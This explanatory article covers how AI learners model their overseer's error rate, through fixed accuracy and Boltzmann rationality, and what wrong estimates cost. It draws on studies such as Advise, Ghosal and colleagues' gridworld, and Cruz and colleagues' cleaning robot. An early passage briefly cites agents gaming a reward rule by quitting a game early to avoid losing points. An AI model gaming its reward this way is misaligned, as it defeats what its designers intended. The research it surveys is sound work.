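# When an AI's Built-in Estimate of Its Overseer's Error Rate Is Wrong

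## What it means for a learner to model its overseer's mistakes

Many AI systems learn what to do from people who correct them, and those people are sometimes mistaken. Some of these systems allow for this with a numerical estimate of how often, or how badly, the person in charge gets it wrong. Suppose a household robot puts the good glasses on the top shelf and its owner says "wrong". The glasses may belong in the cupboard, or the owner may have mistaken them for everyday tumblers at a glance and objected to a correct placement. Because she would say "wrong" in either case, the robot has to weigh its own evidence about where glasses go against an assumption about how reliable her objections are. If that assumption is off, the robot will draw the wrong lesson from her objection.

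The overseer is whoever gives the labels, comparisons, demonstrations, orders or stop commands, and it can be another system. Here the owner is the overseer and the robot is the learner. The learner's error model is its assumption about how the overseer's feedback depends on what is actually right. A hat marks the learner's estimate of a quantity, so if C is the owner's actual accuracy, Ĉ is the robot's estimate of it.

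### Learning a goal from feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. A designer usually writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Writing the rule is the hard part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps people around the house, for which there is no obvious reward function. It also collects cases of agents that exploited the rule they had, for example by quitting a game early to avoid losing points.

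In reward learning, the learner infers a rule from what the overseer does instead of being given one. The idea entered AI as inverse reinforcement learning, which means watching someone behave and working out what goal the behaviour serves. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every action as good as any other. A learner can handle this ambiguity by assigning probabilities to many candidate goals and updating them as feedback comes in. The updated probabilities are its posterior.

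Besides giving demonstrations, the overseer can provide evidence by labelling an action "right" or "wrong", saying which of two attempts she prefers, pushing the robot's arm onto a better path, or switching the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to read all of these as choices from a set of options. In a comparison the options are the two attempts, and in a demonstration they are everything the overseer could have demonstrated. With the off switch, she can press the button or do nothing. Pressing it amounts to preferring what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, to whatever it was about to do, and the learner can update on that preference as it would on any other comparison.

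Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this reading. Nobody observes the options the overseer had in mind, and a learner that assumes the wrong ones may infer the wrong reward.

### A fixed accuracy

Once feedback counts as evidence, the learner needs a view on how good the evidence is. The simplest view is that each piece of feedback is right with some fixed probability C, the overseer's accuracy, and wrong with probability ε = 1 − C, the error rate. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm called Advise on this assumption. Advise counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for an action, takes the difference Δ, and computes

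P(the action is right) = Ĉ^Δ / (Ĉ^Δ + (1 − Ĉ)^Δ).

With an estimated accuracy of Ĉ = 0.8, one more "right" label than "wrong" gives a probability of 0.8, and three more "right" than "wrong" give about 0.985. Equal numbers cancel and leave 0.5, the formula's value before any labels arrive. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a teacher with an accuracy of 0.5 gives random labels, which carry no information, and one with an accuracy of 1 makes no mistakes.

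Griffith and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the right answer but noise in the channel garbles it on the way to the learner, as when a thumb lands on the wrong button. Such mistakes are independent of one another and of the action in question, so with enough labels, the correct ones will outnumber them. But Advise relies on a prior estimate of C, the overseer's accuracy. In the main experiments, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a simulated overseer gave labels from a hand-made answer key at an accuracy the experimenters chose. They therefore knew the true C, but the household robot doesn't know its overseer's.

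Most earlier methods converted "right" into a reward, such as +1, and "wrong" into a penalty, then added these to the agent's other rewards. An unreliable overseer still does damage in such a system, but the system has no parameter for how often the overseer is wrong, only reward sizes and decay rates that someone must tune by hand.

### Boltzmann rationality

A fixed accuracy takes no account of what is at stake. The other standard error model does. A Boltzmann-rational overseer picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value):

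P(overseer picks c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality coefficient β controls how strongly the choice favours better options. At β = 0 the overseer picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best. When there are only two options and one is better by an amount d, the formula shrinks to

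P(overseer picks the better one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)).

The two error models differ in whether the overseer's error rate depends on the stakes. Suppose the owner judges where a tumbler goes, and the better choice is worth 1 unit more than the worse one. Later she judges whether to leave a pan on a lit hob, and the gap is 5 units. An overseer with a fixed accuracy of 0.9 gets each question wrong 10 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational overseer with β = 1 gets the tumbler wrong 27 per cent of the time and the pan wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time.

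The choice of model changes what the robot should conclude from an objection. Under the fixed model, "wrong" is equally strong evidence whether it concerns a tumbler or a fire. Under the Boltzmann model, an objection about the pan nearly rules out any goal under which the owner would be making a serious mistake by objecting, while goals under which the mistake would be minor remain plausible.

Whether the Boltzmann model or a constant error rate is more realistic depends on why people err. People who err because two options are hard to tell apart will roughly follow the Boltzmann formula, since bigger differences are easier to see. A slip of the thumb is equally likely whether the difference is big or small. A model can also combine the two kinds of error. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one from 2017, by Christiano and colleagues, that assumes people follow the Boltzmann formula nine times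 in ten and answer at random otherwise.

β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward. Double every reward and halve β, and each probability in the formula stays exactly where it was. So "β = 1" describes a careful overseer on one scale and a careless one on another, which matters for the habit of using 1 as a default.

### Where the models came from

The fixed-accuracy model works like a biased coin and needs little historical background. The Boltzmann model has a longer history, mostly outside AI. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to the study of human choice in psychology, where Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people perceive the value of each option with some random disturbance and then pick whichever looks best. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this process produces the model's exponential formula, though Thurstone himself used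 a different distribution. Bradley and Terry published the version for pairs in 1952. In 1959 Luce derived the same family of formulas from an axiom, roughly that the odds between two options shouldn't depend on what other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden credited Thurstone, Marschak and Luce when he recalled in Access Magazine how he made the theory usable with real data.

Two lines of work brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning at nearly the same time. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) wanted to drop the requirement that the expert be infallible. They treated each of the expert's actions as evidence and made better actions exponentially more likely. The exponent included a parameter, equivalent to β, that they described as the "degree of confidence" in the expert's ability to choose well. In a footnote, they acknowledged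 that the probabilities should strictly depend on this parameter too, but that it is simpler to treat it as a fixed setting. The method therefore uses Bayesian inference to estimate the expert's goals, but takes her level of competence as given.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed the problem that many probability distributions over routes are consistent with what a set of demonstrators did on average. They chose the distribution that makes no further assumptions, and in it better routes are exponentially more likely. They fitted it to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, data they described as noisy and imperfect.

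The two versions can assign different probabilities even with the same rewards. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model compares whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third. A model like Ramachandran and Amir's, which compares actions one junction at a time, gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others. A description of an overseer as "Boltzmann-rational" therefore also needs to specify what the overseer is choosing between.

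Jeon and colleagues later gave another justification for the Boltzmann formula, one that doesn't require anyone to calculate exponentials. If an overseer settles for good enough, so that her choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average, the model that assumes the least else about her is the Boltzmann formula. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

None of this determines the value of β, and researchers have mostly not measured it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier work and found that researchers often left β out, which implicitly sets it to 1, or picked a value by rule of thumb and applied it to every kind of feedback. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which proposes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, makes the same criticism and adds that the practice is especially common with simulated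 feedback. Ghosal and colleagues object to using one value because kinds of feedback differ in difficulty. Steering a robot arm through a whole task is harder than saying which of two attempts looked better, so the same person should have a lower β when steering than when comparing.

Leaving β out isn't always a mistake. Ziebart and colleagues can omit it from their formula because they fit the size of the reward weights to the data. Only the product of β and reward affects the predictions, so a learner that can rescale its rewards can compensate for a wrong β. It can't do this when something else sets the scale, such as a fixed list of candidate reward functions. A second kind of feedback with a different reliability also prevents it, because no single rescaling can correct for both kinds of feedback.

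### Over-trust, under-trust and other faults

A learner over-trusts its overseer when it assumes a lower error rate than she has (Ĉ > C), or a higher rationality coefficient (β̂ > β). If a household robot's owner gives correct labels 70 per cent of the time and the robot assumes 95 per cent, it will treat many of her mistakes as instructions and rearrange the kitchen accordingly. A robot that under-trusts her, assuming 55 per cent when the truth is 95, will keep putting the glasses on the top shelf after several valid objections, because each one barely changes its estimate of what she wants. In both cases the owner loses value because the robot acts on the learned goal instead of the true one, a loss the literature calls regret.

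Both are cases of misspecification, the general term for a mismatch between the process that produces the feedback and the one the learner assumes. In both cases, the error model has the right form but contains one wrong number, and correcting that number would fix the model.

Sometimes no error rate would make the learner's model of its overseer correct, because the model has the wrong form. If the owner mistakes the crystal for tumblers every evening because the light is poor, her errors aren't independent like coin flips, and they won't average out even over a hundred evenings of objections.

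The error model can also be right while the list of candidate goals is wrong. Suppose the owner wants her grandmother's glasses kept apart from the rest, but the robot's candidate goals mention only size and fragility. She applies her rule without error, but no goal the robot can represent fits all her corrections, so the best available explanation is that some of them were mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues raise the same problem in route planning. When the planner captures only part of what matters to a driver, no reward function it can express will fully account for the driver's choices.

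To the learner, this fault looks just like an unreliable overseer, so the faults are hard to tell apart in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues mention work by Bobu and colleagues that uses this resemblance, adjusting β to compensate when the reward model is too simple to express what the person wants. A robot that did this in the kitchen would end up with a low β̂ for an owner who never errs, which is under-trust by the definition above. That setting may still be sensible if the robot can't represent what she is asking for, because a high β̂ would push it towards whichever wrong goal best fit her corrections.

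## How the assumed error rate sets the weight of a correction

Suppose the household robot puts a glass on the top shelf, 80 per cent sure that it belongs there, and its owner says "wrong". The robot should lower its confidence according to C, her actual accuracy, but it uses Ĉ, the accuracy it assumes. If every label is right with the same fixed probability, Bayes' rule gives both the correct drop in confidence and the actual one exactly, so the effect of a wrong estimate is easiest to see in this case.

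### Labels as additions to the log-odds

If the glass is in the right place, the owner says "wrong" only by mistake, which the robot expects with probability 1 − Ĉ. If the glass is in the wrong place, the robot expects her to say "wrong" with probability Ĉ. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's odds by the ratio of the two:

new odds that the placement is right = old odds × (1 − Ĉ) / Ĉ.

A "right" label multiplies the odds by Ĉ / (1 − Ĉ) instead. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so every "right" adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and every "wrong" subtracts it:

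ŵ = log(Ĉ / (1 − Ĉ)).

This amount is the weight of a label. It is zero at Ĉ = 0.5 and grows without limit as Ĉ approaches 1.

A confidence of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. If the owner's true accuracy is 0.75, a robot that assumes the correct figure divides its odds by 3 when she objects and ends up 57 per cent sure of the top shelf. A robot that assumes 0.95 divides by 19 and ends up 17 per cent sure. One that assumes 0.60 divides by 1.5 and remains 73 per cent sure. The table also shows how many objections in a row it would take to bring each robot below 50 per cent, if each objection were a fresh judgement.

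| Assumed accuracy Ĉ | Weight ŵ | Confidence after one "wrong" | Objections needed to fall below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 17% | 1 |
| 0.75 (true) | 1.10 | 57% | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 73% | 4 |

If the glass can go in only two places, the robot moves it when its confidence drops below one half. If its confidence before the objection was p, a single "wrong" is enough exactly when Ĉ / (1 − Ĉ) > p / (1 − p), or equivalently, Ĉ > p. The robot therefore gives way to one correction only if it assumes its owner is more reliable than its own prior judgement.

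With that rule, we can work out how much accuracy the robot loses when its estimate is wrong. Here the robot's own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time and the owner's 75, so it should stand firm and leave the glass alone after one objection. The robot that assumes 0.95 gives way every time, so it is right only 75 per cent of the time, a loss of five percentage points. Trusting her too little can reduce accuracy more. If her true accuracy were 0.95 and the robot assumed 0.75, it would stand firm and be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 95. But some wrong estimates make no difference at first. The robot that assumes 0.60 also leaves the glass alone after one objection, as it should, and goes wrong only when it ignores the second and third.

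The weight is much more sensitive to Ĉ when Ĉ is near 1. Raising Ĉ from 0.55 to 0.59 adds about 0.16 to the weight, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 1.65.

The same weight appears in voting theory. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies a panel of experts who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with their own probability of being right. It starts from a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that, if both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best way to combine the experts' answers is a vote weighted by each expert's log-odds of being right. Under this rule, one expert with an accuracy of 0.95 outvotes two with 0.75 but loses to three.

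Berend and Kontorovich also consider accuracies estimated from a track record. An expert who got every test question right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, even if there were only three questions. For short records they analyse the weight Ĉ − ½, where Ĉ is the estimated accuracy. This weight can never exceed one half, but a panel using it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding member.

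### What more feedback repairs

If the owner has said "right" Δ more times than "wrong", the labels add ŵΔ to the robot's log-odds when they should add wΔ, where ŵ is the weight at the accuracy the robot assumes and w is the weight at her true accuracy. A wrong estimate therefore has the same effect as counting each label ŵ/w times. If her true accuracy is 0.75, a robot that assumes 0.95 in effect counts each label 2.7 times, and one that assumes 0.60 counts it 0.37 times.

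Miscounting in this way doesn't change which answer is ahead. If the owner is right more often than not and her errors are independent, any Ĉ above one half eventually leads the robot to the right shelf. The simulations in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) fit this. A learner given only "right" and "wrong" labels converged completely in both test tasks when fewer than half the labels were wrong, but learning broke down when half or more were wrong.

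The damage comes earlier, while the robot is still learning. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure of the wrong shelf and its owner's accuracy is 0.75. It needs about 8 labels on average to reach even odds if it knows her accuracy, and about 23 if it assumes 0.60. If it assumes 0.95, it needs only about 3, but it abandons a correct belief just as quickly after an unlucky run of her mistakes. If the robot acts while its belief is wrong, it misplaces glasses.

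Over-trust also produces false confidence. Suppose a robot starts with no opinion on the glass's placement and hears three more objections than approvals. If the owner's true accuracy is 0.75, there is a 1 in 28 chance that the placement was right. A robot that assumes 0.95 puts that chance at 1 in 6,860. A robot that assumed the correct accuracy would also move the glass, so the difference doesn't show until the robot has to decide whether to check with its owner before doing something it can't undo.

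A wrong weight also makes the owner's labels count for too much or too little against the robot's other evidence. If the robot has observed where the rest of the family puts the glasses, two careless remarks from the owner can override weeks of observation when ŵ is too high, and a few days of observation can override her labels when it is too low. Her labels will eventually settle the question, but only if she keeps giving them.

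None of this holds if the estimate and the truth lie on opposite sides of one half. When Ĉ is below one half, ŵ is negative and the robot inverts feedback, so "right" makes it less confident. This is correct if the overseer is usually wrong. A label from an overseer with an accuracy of 0.2 carries as much information as one from an overseer with an accuracy of 0.8, provided the learner knows which it is dealing with. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz built this into a neural network's training in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*. As the assumed accuracy approaches zero, their method amounts to ordinary training with every label flipped. If the overseer is actually reliable, inverting her feedback takes the learner further from what she wants with each label. Trusting the labels of an overseer who is usually wrong is equally bad.

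Human feedback can have an accuracy near one half. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models its simulated users on an earlier trial in which people judged a learner's actions correctly 48.47 per cent of the time and gave correct advice about which action to take 94.87 per cent of the time. The judgements carried almost no information, so their proper weight was about −0.06. A learner that assumed an accuracy of 0.8 would have given each one a weight of 1.39.

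### How Advise uses the number

Griffith and colleagues designed Advise to run alongside a learner that also gets rewards from its environment. Earlier their formula gave the probability that a single action is right, considered on its own. To choose among several actions, they add the assumption that the overseer has exactly one best action in mind for each situation, so that a "right" for one action counts against the others. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting rule compactly. The feedback policy π_F gives each action a probability proportional to

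Ĉ^Δ × (1 − Ĉ)^(−Δ),

with Δ counted separately for each action. This is exp(ŵΔ), the log-odds weight again, now spread over several actions.

The learner has a second opinion from its own experience. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over how much reward each action will bring in the long run. By sampling from those distributions many times and counting how often each action comes out best, the learner obtains a second set of probabilities, π_R. Advise multiplies the two sets together, action by action, and rescales the products to sum to one:

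π ∝ π_R × π_F.

Suppose Pac-Man's own experience gives probabilities of 0.4 to going left, 0.3 to up, 0.2 to right and 0.1 to down, and the overseer has objected once to left and approved once of up. With Ĉ = 0.8, Advise divides the probability of left by 4 and multiplies that of up by 4. After rescaling, left has a probability of about 6 per cent and up has 75. With Ĉ = 0.55, the factor is only 1.22, which leaves left at 33 per cent and up at 37, so the labels do little more than reverse left's small lead. As Ĉ approaches 1, so does the probability of up, whatever the learner's own experience suggests.

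Multiplying the two sets of probabilities is the right way to combine them if they are independent and each accurately reflects its own uncertainty. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian Q-learning meets the second condition only approximately. Its uncertainty shrinks too quickly, and they adjusted an exploration setting by hand to compensate. So Advise can go wrong even with a perfect Ĉ, because the probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning may carry too much weight.

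### The test of wrong estimates

Griffith and colleagues tested how much a wrong estimate matters by running Advise with three values of Ĉ while keeping the simulated overseer's accuracy at 0.8. The overseer commented on half the learner's steps. The games were Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger on a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. Each learning curve averages 500 runs of 300 games.

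With Ĉ = 0.55, Advise learned about as fast as a learner with no overseer. The weight at 0.55 is about one seventh of the weight at 0.8, so the learner hardly used the good advice it received. With Ĉ = 1.0, Advise learned faster in both games than it did with the true value.

The paper doesn't explain why over-trust helped, but two features of the set-up probably contributed. The grids are tiny and the overseer comments often, so the learner soon has several labels for the actions it tries most, and the mistakes largely cancel out regardless of how much weight each one carries. The learner also samples its moves from π, so a heavier weight makes it waste fewer moves on actions that have more objections than approvals.

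Both advantages depend on frequent feedback. With one label per action and a true accuracy of 0.8, a learner that treats labels as certain will be confidently wrong about one action in five. With nine labels per action, the majority is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Frequency also matters because the overseer comments only on the action the learner has just taken. If she mistakenly objects to a good move and the learner trusts her completely, it stops making that move, and she can't correct herself until it tries the move again. If comments are frequent, the alternatives soon collect objections too and the learner returns to the good move, but if comments are rare, it can be stuck with something worse for a long time.

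Griffith and colleagues similarly warn that overestimating C can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially if feedback is very infrequent. They advise using the closest overestimate of the true value. This modest recommendation rests on a narrow test of two small games, with one true accuracy and one frequency of feedback. Research on the rationality coefficient β points towards underestimating it instead.

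Erskine and colleagues later found over-trust harmful in a Pac-Man test. They fixed Ĉ at 0.8 and set the simulated overseer's true accuracy to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The learner did poorly whenever the two numbers differed, even at 0.6, where the overseer was still right more than half the time. A version that estimated the overseer's accuracy as it learned did well at all four values, so the poor results don't simply reflect worse feedback. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had also reported a "severe impact" from wrongly fixing the value at 0.8. Erskine and colleagues got their best result with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 when the overseer's true accuracy was also 0.8.

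A correct estimate of the overseer's accuracy can't make up for labels that carry little information. Wei and colleagues always gave their neural-network version of Advise the true accuracy of its simulated overseer, in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. They averaged its performance over 100 random choices of the other settings. It clearly beat a learner without an overseer when the labels were perfect, but did only about as well as that learner when the labels were right 60 per cent of the time. They also made the influence of the labels fade over time, because a network can overfit noisy labels even when it is given the overseer's true accuracy.

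### Systems without an explicit estimate

Griffith and colleagues also tested a reward-based method called action biasing, in which the running total of rewards and penalties for an action influences how often the learner chooses it. When feedback accuracy was 0.8, rewards of 500 and 1,000 both gave good results. At an accuracy of 0.55, a reward of 1,000 made the Pac-Man learner perform far worse than one without feedback, and the best reward size was zero. The reward size acted as an assumed accuracy, so it also had to suit the overseer.

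When the experimenters enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars, Advise still improved learning, but action biasing and two other reward-based methods had almost no effect until they were retuned for the larger game. Advise's estimate, Ĉ, describes only the overseer, so it can stay the same when the game changes. This is an argument for making the estimate explicit, even at the risk of getting it wrong.

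### Human teachers

All these experiments used simulated overseers whose errors followed the assumed model. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried Advise's method with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner then played 1,000 games with the volunteers' labels available from the start and Ĉ fixed at 0.7.

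On one board the average score was 462 with the volunteers' labels, 444 with a simulated overseer's labels and 426 with no labels. On a harder board the scores were 413, 372 and 354. The researchers had expected the simulated overseer's labels to work best, but it marked every departure from its one winning strategy as wrong, including moves that would also have won, whereas people accepted several good strategies. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by adding a small penalty to all but one of the equally good moves, which made their assumption of a single best action true.

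The experiment supports a moderate default, but it doesn't show how close 0.7 was to the truth. Cederborg and colleagues didn't vary Ĉ or report how accurate their volunteers were. They also say in a footnote that treating errors as independent is an approximation, since a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

Their other findings suggest that a person's accuracy isn't fixed. The volunteers gave no label about 30 per cent of the time. When the experimenters told some of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the quality of their labels fell to 447 on the first board and 371 on the second. Yet with labels given under the original, open instructions, the learner did better when it counted silence as "good". Part of that benefit came from the videos, which showed fairly competent play. A learner that counted every filmed move as good did better than one that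 counted every move as bad.

People giving feedback can also mean something other than "this action is right". *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes systems that treat the same feedback as a reward, or as a comment on whether an action improves on the learner's current behavior. It cites simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed. If it isn't, no value of Ĉ makes the log-odds weight correct.

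### Obedience as a coin flip

A cruder way to allow for a fallible overseer is to ignore her some of the time. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated robot a "learner obedience" setting, the probability that it follows a piece of advice. The robot had to wipe a table with a sponge while moving a cup out of the way. A second agent that had already learned the task gave advice at a quarter of the steps by naming one of seven actions. They varied how often the advice was sound and how often the robot followed it.

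A robot that followed poor advice a quarter of the time did much better than more obedient robots. Full obedience was best when the advice was perfect, though following only a quarter of it was still far better than learning alone. The results were very sensitive to the quality of the advice. Advice that was correct 75 or 80 per cent of the time brought little or no improvement over learning alone, while at 95 per cent the robot learned about as well as with perfect advice. At 75 per cent, more frequent advice made the results slightly worse. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which a wrong action often ends the attempt with a large penalty.

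Advise got useful results from labels that were right 80 per cent of the time. One likely reason it differs from the cleaning robot is that it pools its labels, though the games aren't comparable in detail. Other judgements of the same action can outweigh a mistaken one before the learner relies on them. The cleaning robot carries out a piece of advice as soon as it accepts it, even if the advice is wrong.

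Obedience limits the damage the overseer can do, but it isn't an estimate of her accuracy either. If her advice is right with probability C and the robot's own choice is right with probability p, then following her a fraction O of the time gives the right action with probability O·C + (1 − O)·p. For any single decision, the best O is therefore 1 if C is greater than p and 0 if C is smaller, which is the threshold from the example of the glass. A robot that doesn't know which is greater can hedge by using a value in between.

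The right setting also changes as the robot learns. Early on, the robot chooses poorly and even mediocre advice helps, but later the same advice makes its choices worse. Cruz and colleagues suggest that future robots should obey less as they gain experience, and return to their teacher in unfamiliar territory. A learner that weighs advice by log-odds does this without a separate rule. Each label keeps the same weight while the learner's own evidence accumulates, so a correction that would have changed its decision in the first week may not do so in the tenth.

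## Misjudging the overseer's rationality when learning goals

A household robot that has learned where one glass goes still doesn't know what its owner cares about in general. To find out, it has to test each piece of feedback against many candidate reward functions at once. Under the Boltzmann model, when the overseer picks option c, the robot updates its belief in a candidate r by

P(r | c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β̂·r(c)) / Σ exp(β̂·r(c′)),

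where P(r) is its belief beforehand and the sum runs over every option she could have picked.

Ghosal and colleagues apply this rule to comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands. They treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one at each step, and multiply the probabilities of those choices. The value of each action includes the rewards it leads to later. For a stop command, the person sees the robot's planned route and chooses when to halt it. Each possible stopping time is an option, valued at the reward collected by then. Jeon and colleagues had allowed only two options, stopping the robot or letting it run, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still does. In every case β̂ multiplies the reward, so it controls how much a candidate goal's probability falls when the overseer's choice looks bad under that goal.

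### Why costly mistakes mislead most

Suppose the robot shows its owner pairs of pictures and asks which outcome she prefers. She always knows the answer, but one time in sixteen she taps the wrong picture. Some pairs show a tumbler in the right place and the wrong place, outcomes that differ by 1 unit under her true goal. Others show a pan on and off a lit hob, which differ by 5 units. For each kind of question, the robot compares her true goal with an alternative under which both outcomes are equally good, so either answer has a probability of one half.

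A right answer can at most double the odds of the true goal, because the answer's probability can't exceed 1, but a wrong answer can divide those odds by any factor, roughly exp(β̂·d)/2 when the difference d is large. The table shows how many right answers it takes to cancel one wrong one.

| Assumed β̂ | Right answers per mistake, tumbler | Right answers per mistake, pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
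| 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 20.6 |

The owner gives 15 right answers for each wrong one, which is enough for the robot to learn her goal in every case except the last. A robot that assumes β̂ = 3 learns what she wants done with tumblers, but every sixteen answers about the pan make her true goal about 50 times less likely relative to the rival. With a fixed accuracy, any Ĉ above one half eventually led the robot to the right shelf, whereas here more feedback about the pan makes it more confident in the wrong goal.

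β̂ = 3 is nearly correct for tumblers, since a Boltzmann-rational owner who gets them wrong one time in sixteen has a β of 2.7. The same error rate on the pan corresponds to a β of 0.54. A β̂ that suits low-stakes questions can therefore make the AI trust her far too much on high-stakes ones. If her errors did follow the Boltzmann formula, she would rarely make high-stakes errors, but each one would do just as much harm.

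The mixed model that Kaufmann and colleagues describe limits this harm. It assumes that one answer in ten is random, so it never gives a mistake in a comparison a probability below 5 per cent. One mistake can therefore reduce the odds of the true goal by at most a factor of 10 against the rival goal under which both options are equally good, however high the stakes.

### Three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues support the claim that over-trust costs more than under-trust with three propositions.

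**If the human never errs, no β̂ makes her choices look like mistakes under the true reward.** She always picks an option that is at least as good as the others under the true reward, and the Boltzmann formula never gives a better option a lower probability than a worse one. The proposition that the true reward is a best fit to her choices for any β̂ is slightly too strong, because a rival reward can fit them better. Suppose putting the glasses in the cupboard is worth 1 unit more than putting them on the shelf under the true reward, and 2 units more under a rival. The rival then makes her choice of the cupboard more probable at any finite β̂ above zero, although both rewards recommend the cupboard.

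**A higher β̂ makes the learner more confident.** At β̂ = 0, every candidate goal predicts a random choice, so the learner keeps its initial beliefs. As β̂ grows without limit, the probability of any goal under which the overseer's choice wasn't the best falls to zero, whether or not her choice was a mistake, and the learner divides its belief among the few goals that remain.

**After a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ increases.** If the option she picked is worth d less than the best one, the probability of her choice is at most exp(−β̂·d), because the formula's denominator includes a term for the best option. For the pan, where d is 5, this upper bound is about 0.7 per cent at β̂ = 1 and one in 3.3 million at β̂ = 3.

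So a low β̂ leaves the learner unsure but doesn't lead it away from the true goal when the overseer is faultless, while a high β̂ can make it all but rule that goal out when she errs. The propositions don't show how much worse the robot will behave as a result. That depends on which rival goals the mistake makes more probable and whether they call for different actions.

### Five answers in a gridworld

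Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour in simulation. A robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours to reach a goal in the corner, and the reward function gives each colour a value. They scaled the four values to form a vector of length 1 and considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. A simulated Boltzmann-rational person answered five randomly chosen queries of one kind, and the robot then acted on the average of its posterior.

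One robot used the default of β̂ = 1, another knew the true β, and a third used an estimate that was off by only about 0.05 on average. That estimate had been fitted beforehand to the person's feedback on rewards that the robot already knew. The default represents common practice, since developers typically keep β constant when they train language models on human preferences, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

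The researchers scored regret on a scale where 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than moving at random. When the feedback was very noisy, the default robot overestimated its reliability and had clearly higher regret than the other two robots, which performed about equally well. When the person was more rational than the default assumed, the default robot's regret was close to that of the other two. A test with short-sighted demonstrators, whose errors weren't Boltzmann-rational, showed the same asymmetry. Lowering the default to 0.5 narrowed the gap, and raising it to 5 widened it.

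When the default robot underestimated β, the squared distance between its inferred colour values and the true ones rose, even though its regret didn't. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that quite different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. A low β̂ also leaves the posterior broad, which pulls the average of the candidates towards zero without necessarily changing its direction much. That hardly matters if the robot only needs to find the best route, but it would if the robot used the size of the reward to decide whether a task was worth a risk.

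They then tried the method on seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the grid at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how many steps each route spent on each colour. The researchers estimated the robot's β̂ for each reward function from the person's feedback on the other four.

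The fitted value did better than the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the benefit was particularly large when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.34). People answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the default underestimated their rationality, and the simulations had suggested that underestimating it would do little harm.

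The sample was small, with seven people supplying 35 trials. Trials from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-values are too low if the test treated all 35 as independent. The study shows that a default of 1 can fail with real people, but the interface was designed to make demonstrations unreliable, so the study doesn't show how often that default would fail in ordinary use.

### Choosing the next question

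When the robot chooses its own questions, β̂ also affects which questions it asks. For each possible question, the robot predicts how likely each answer is and how much that answer would narrow its posterior. It then asks the question with the largest expected information gain.

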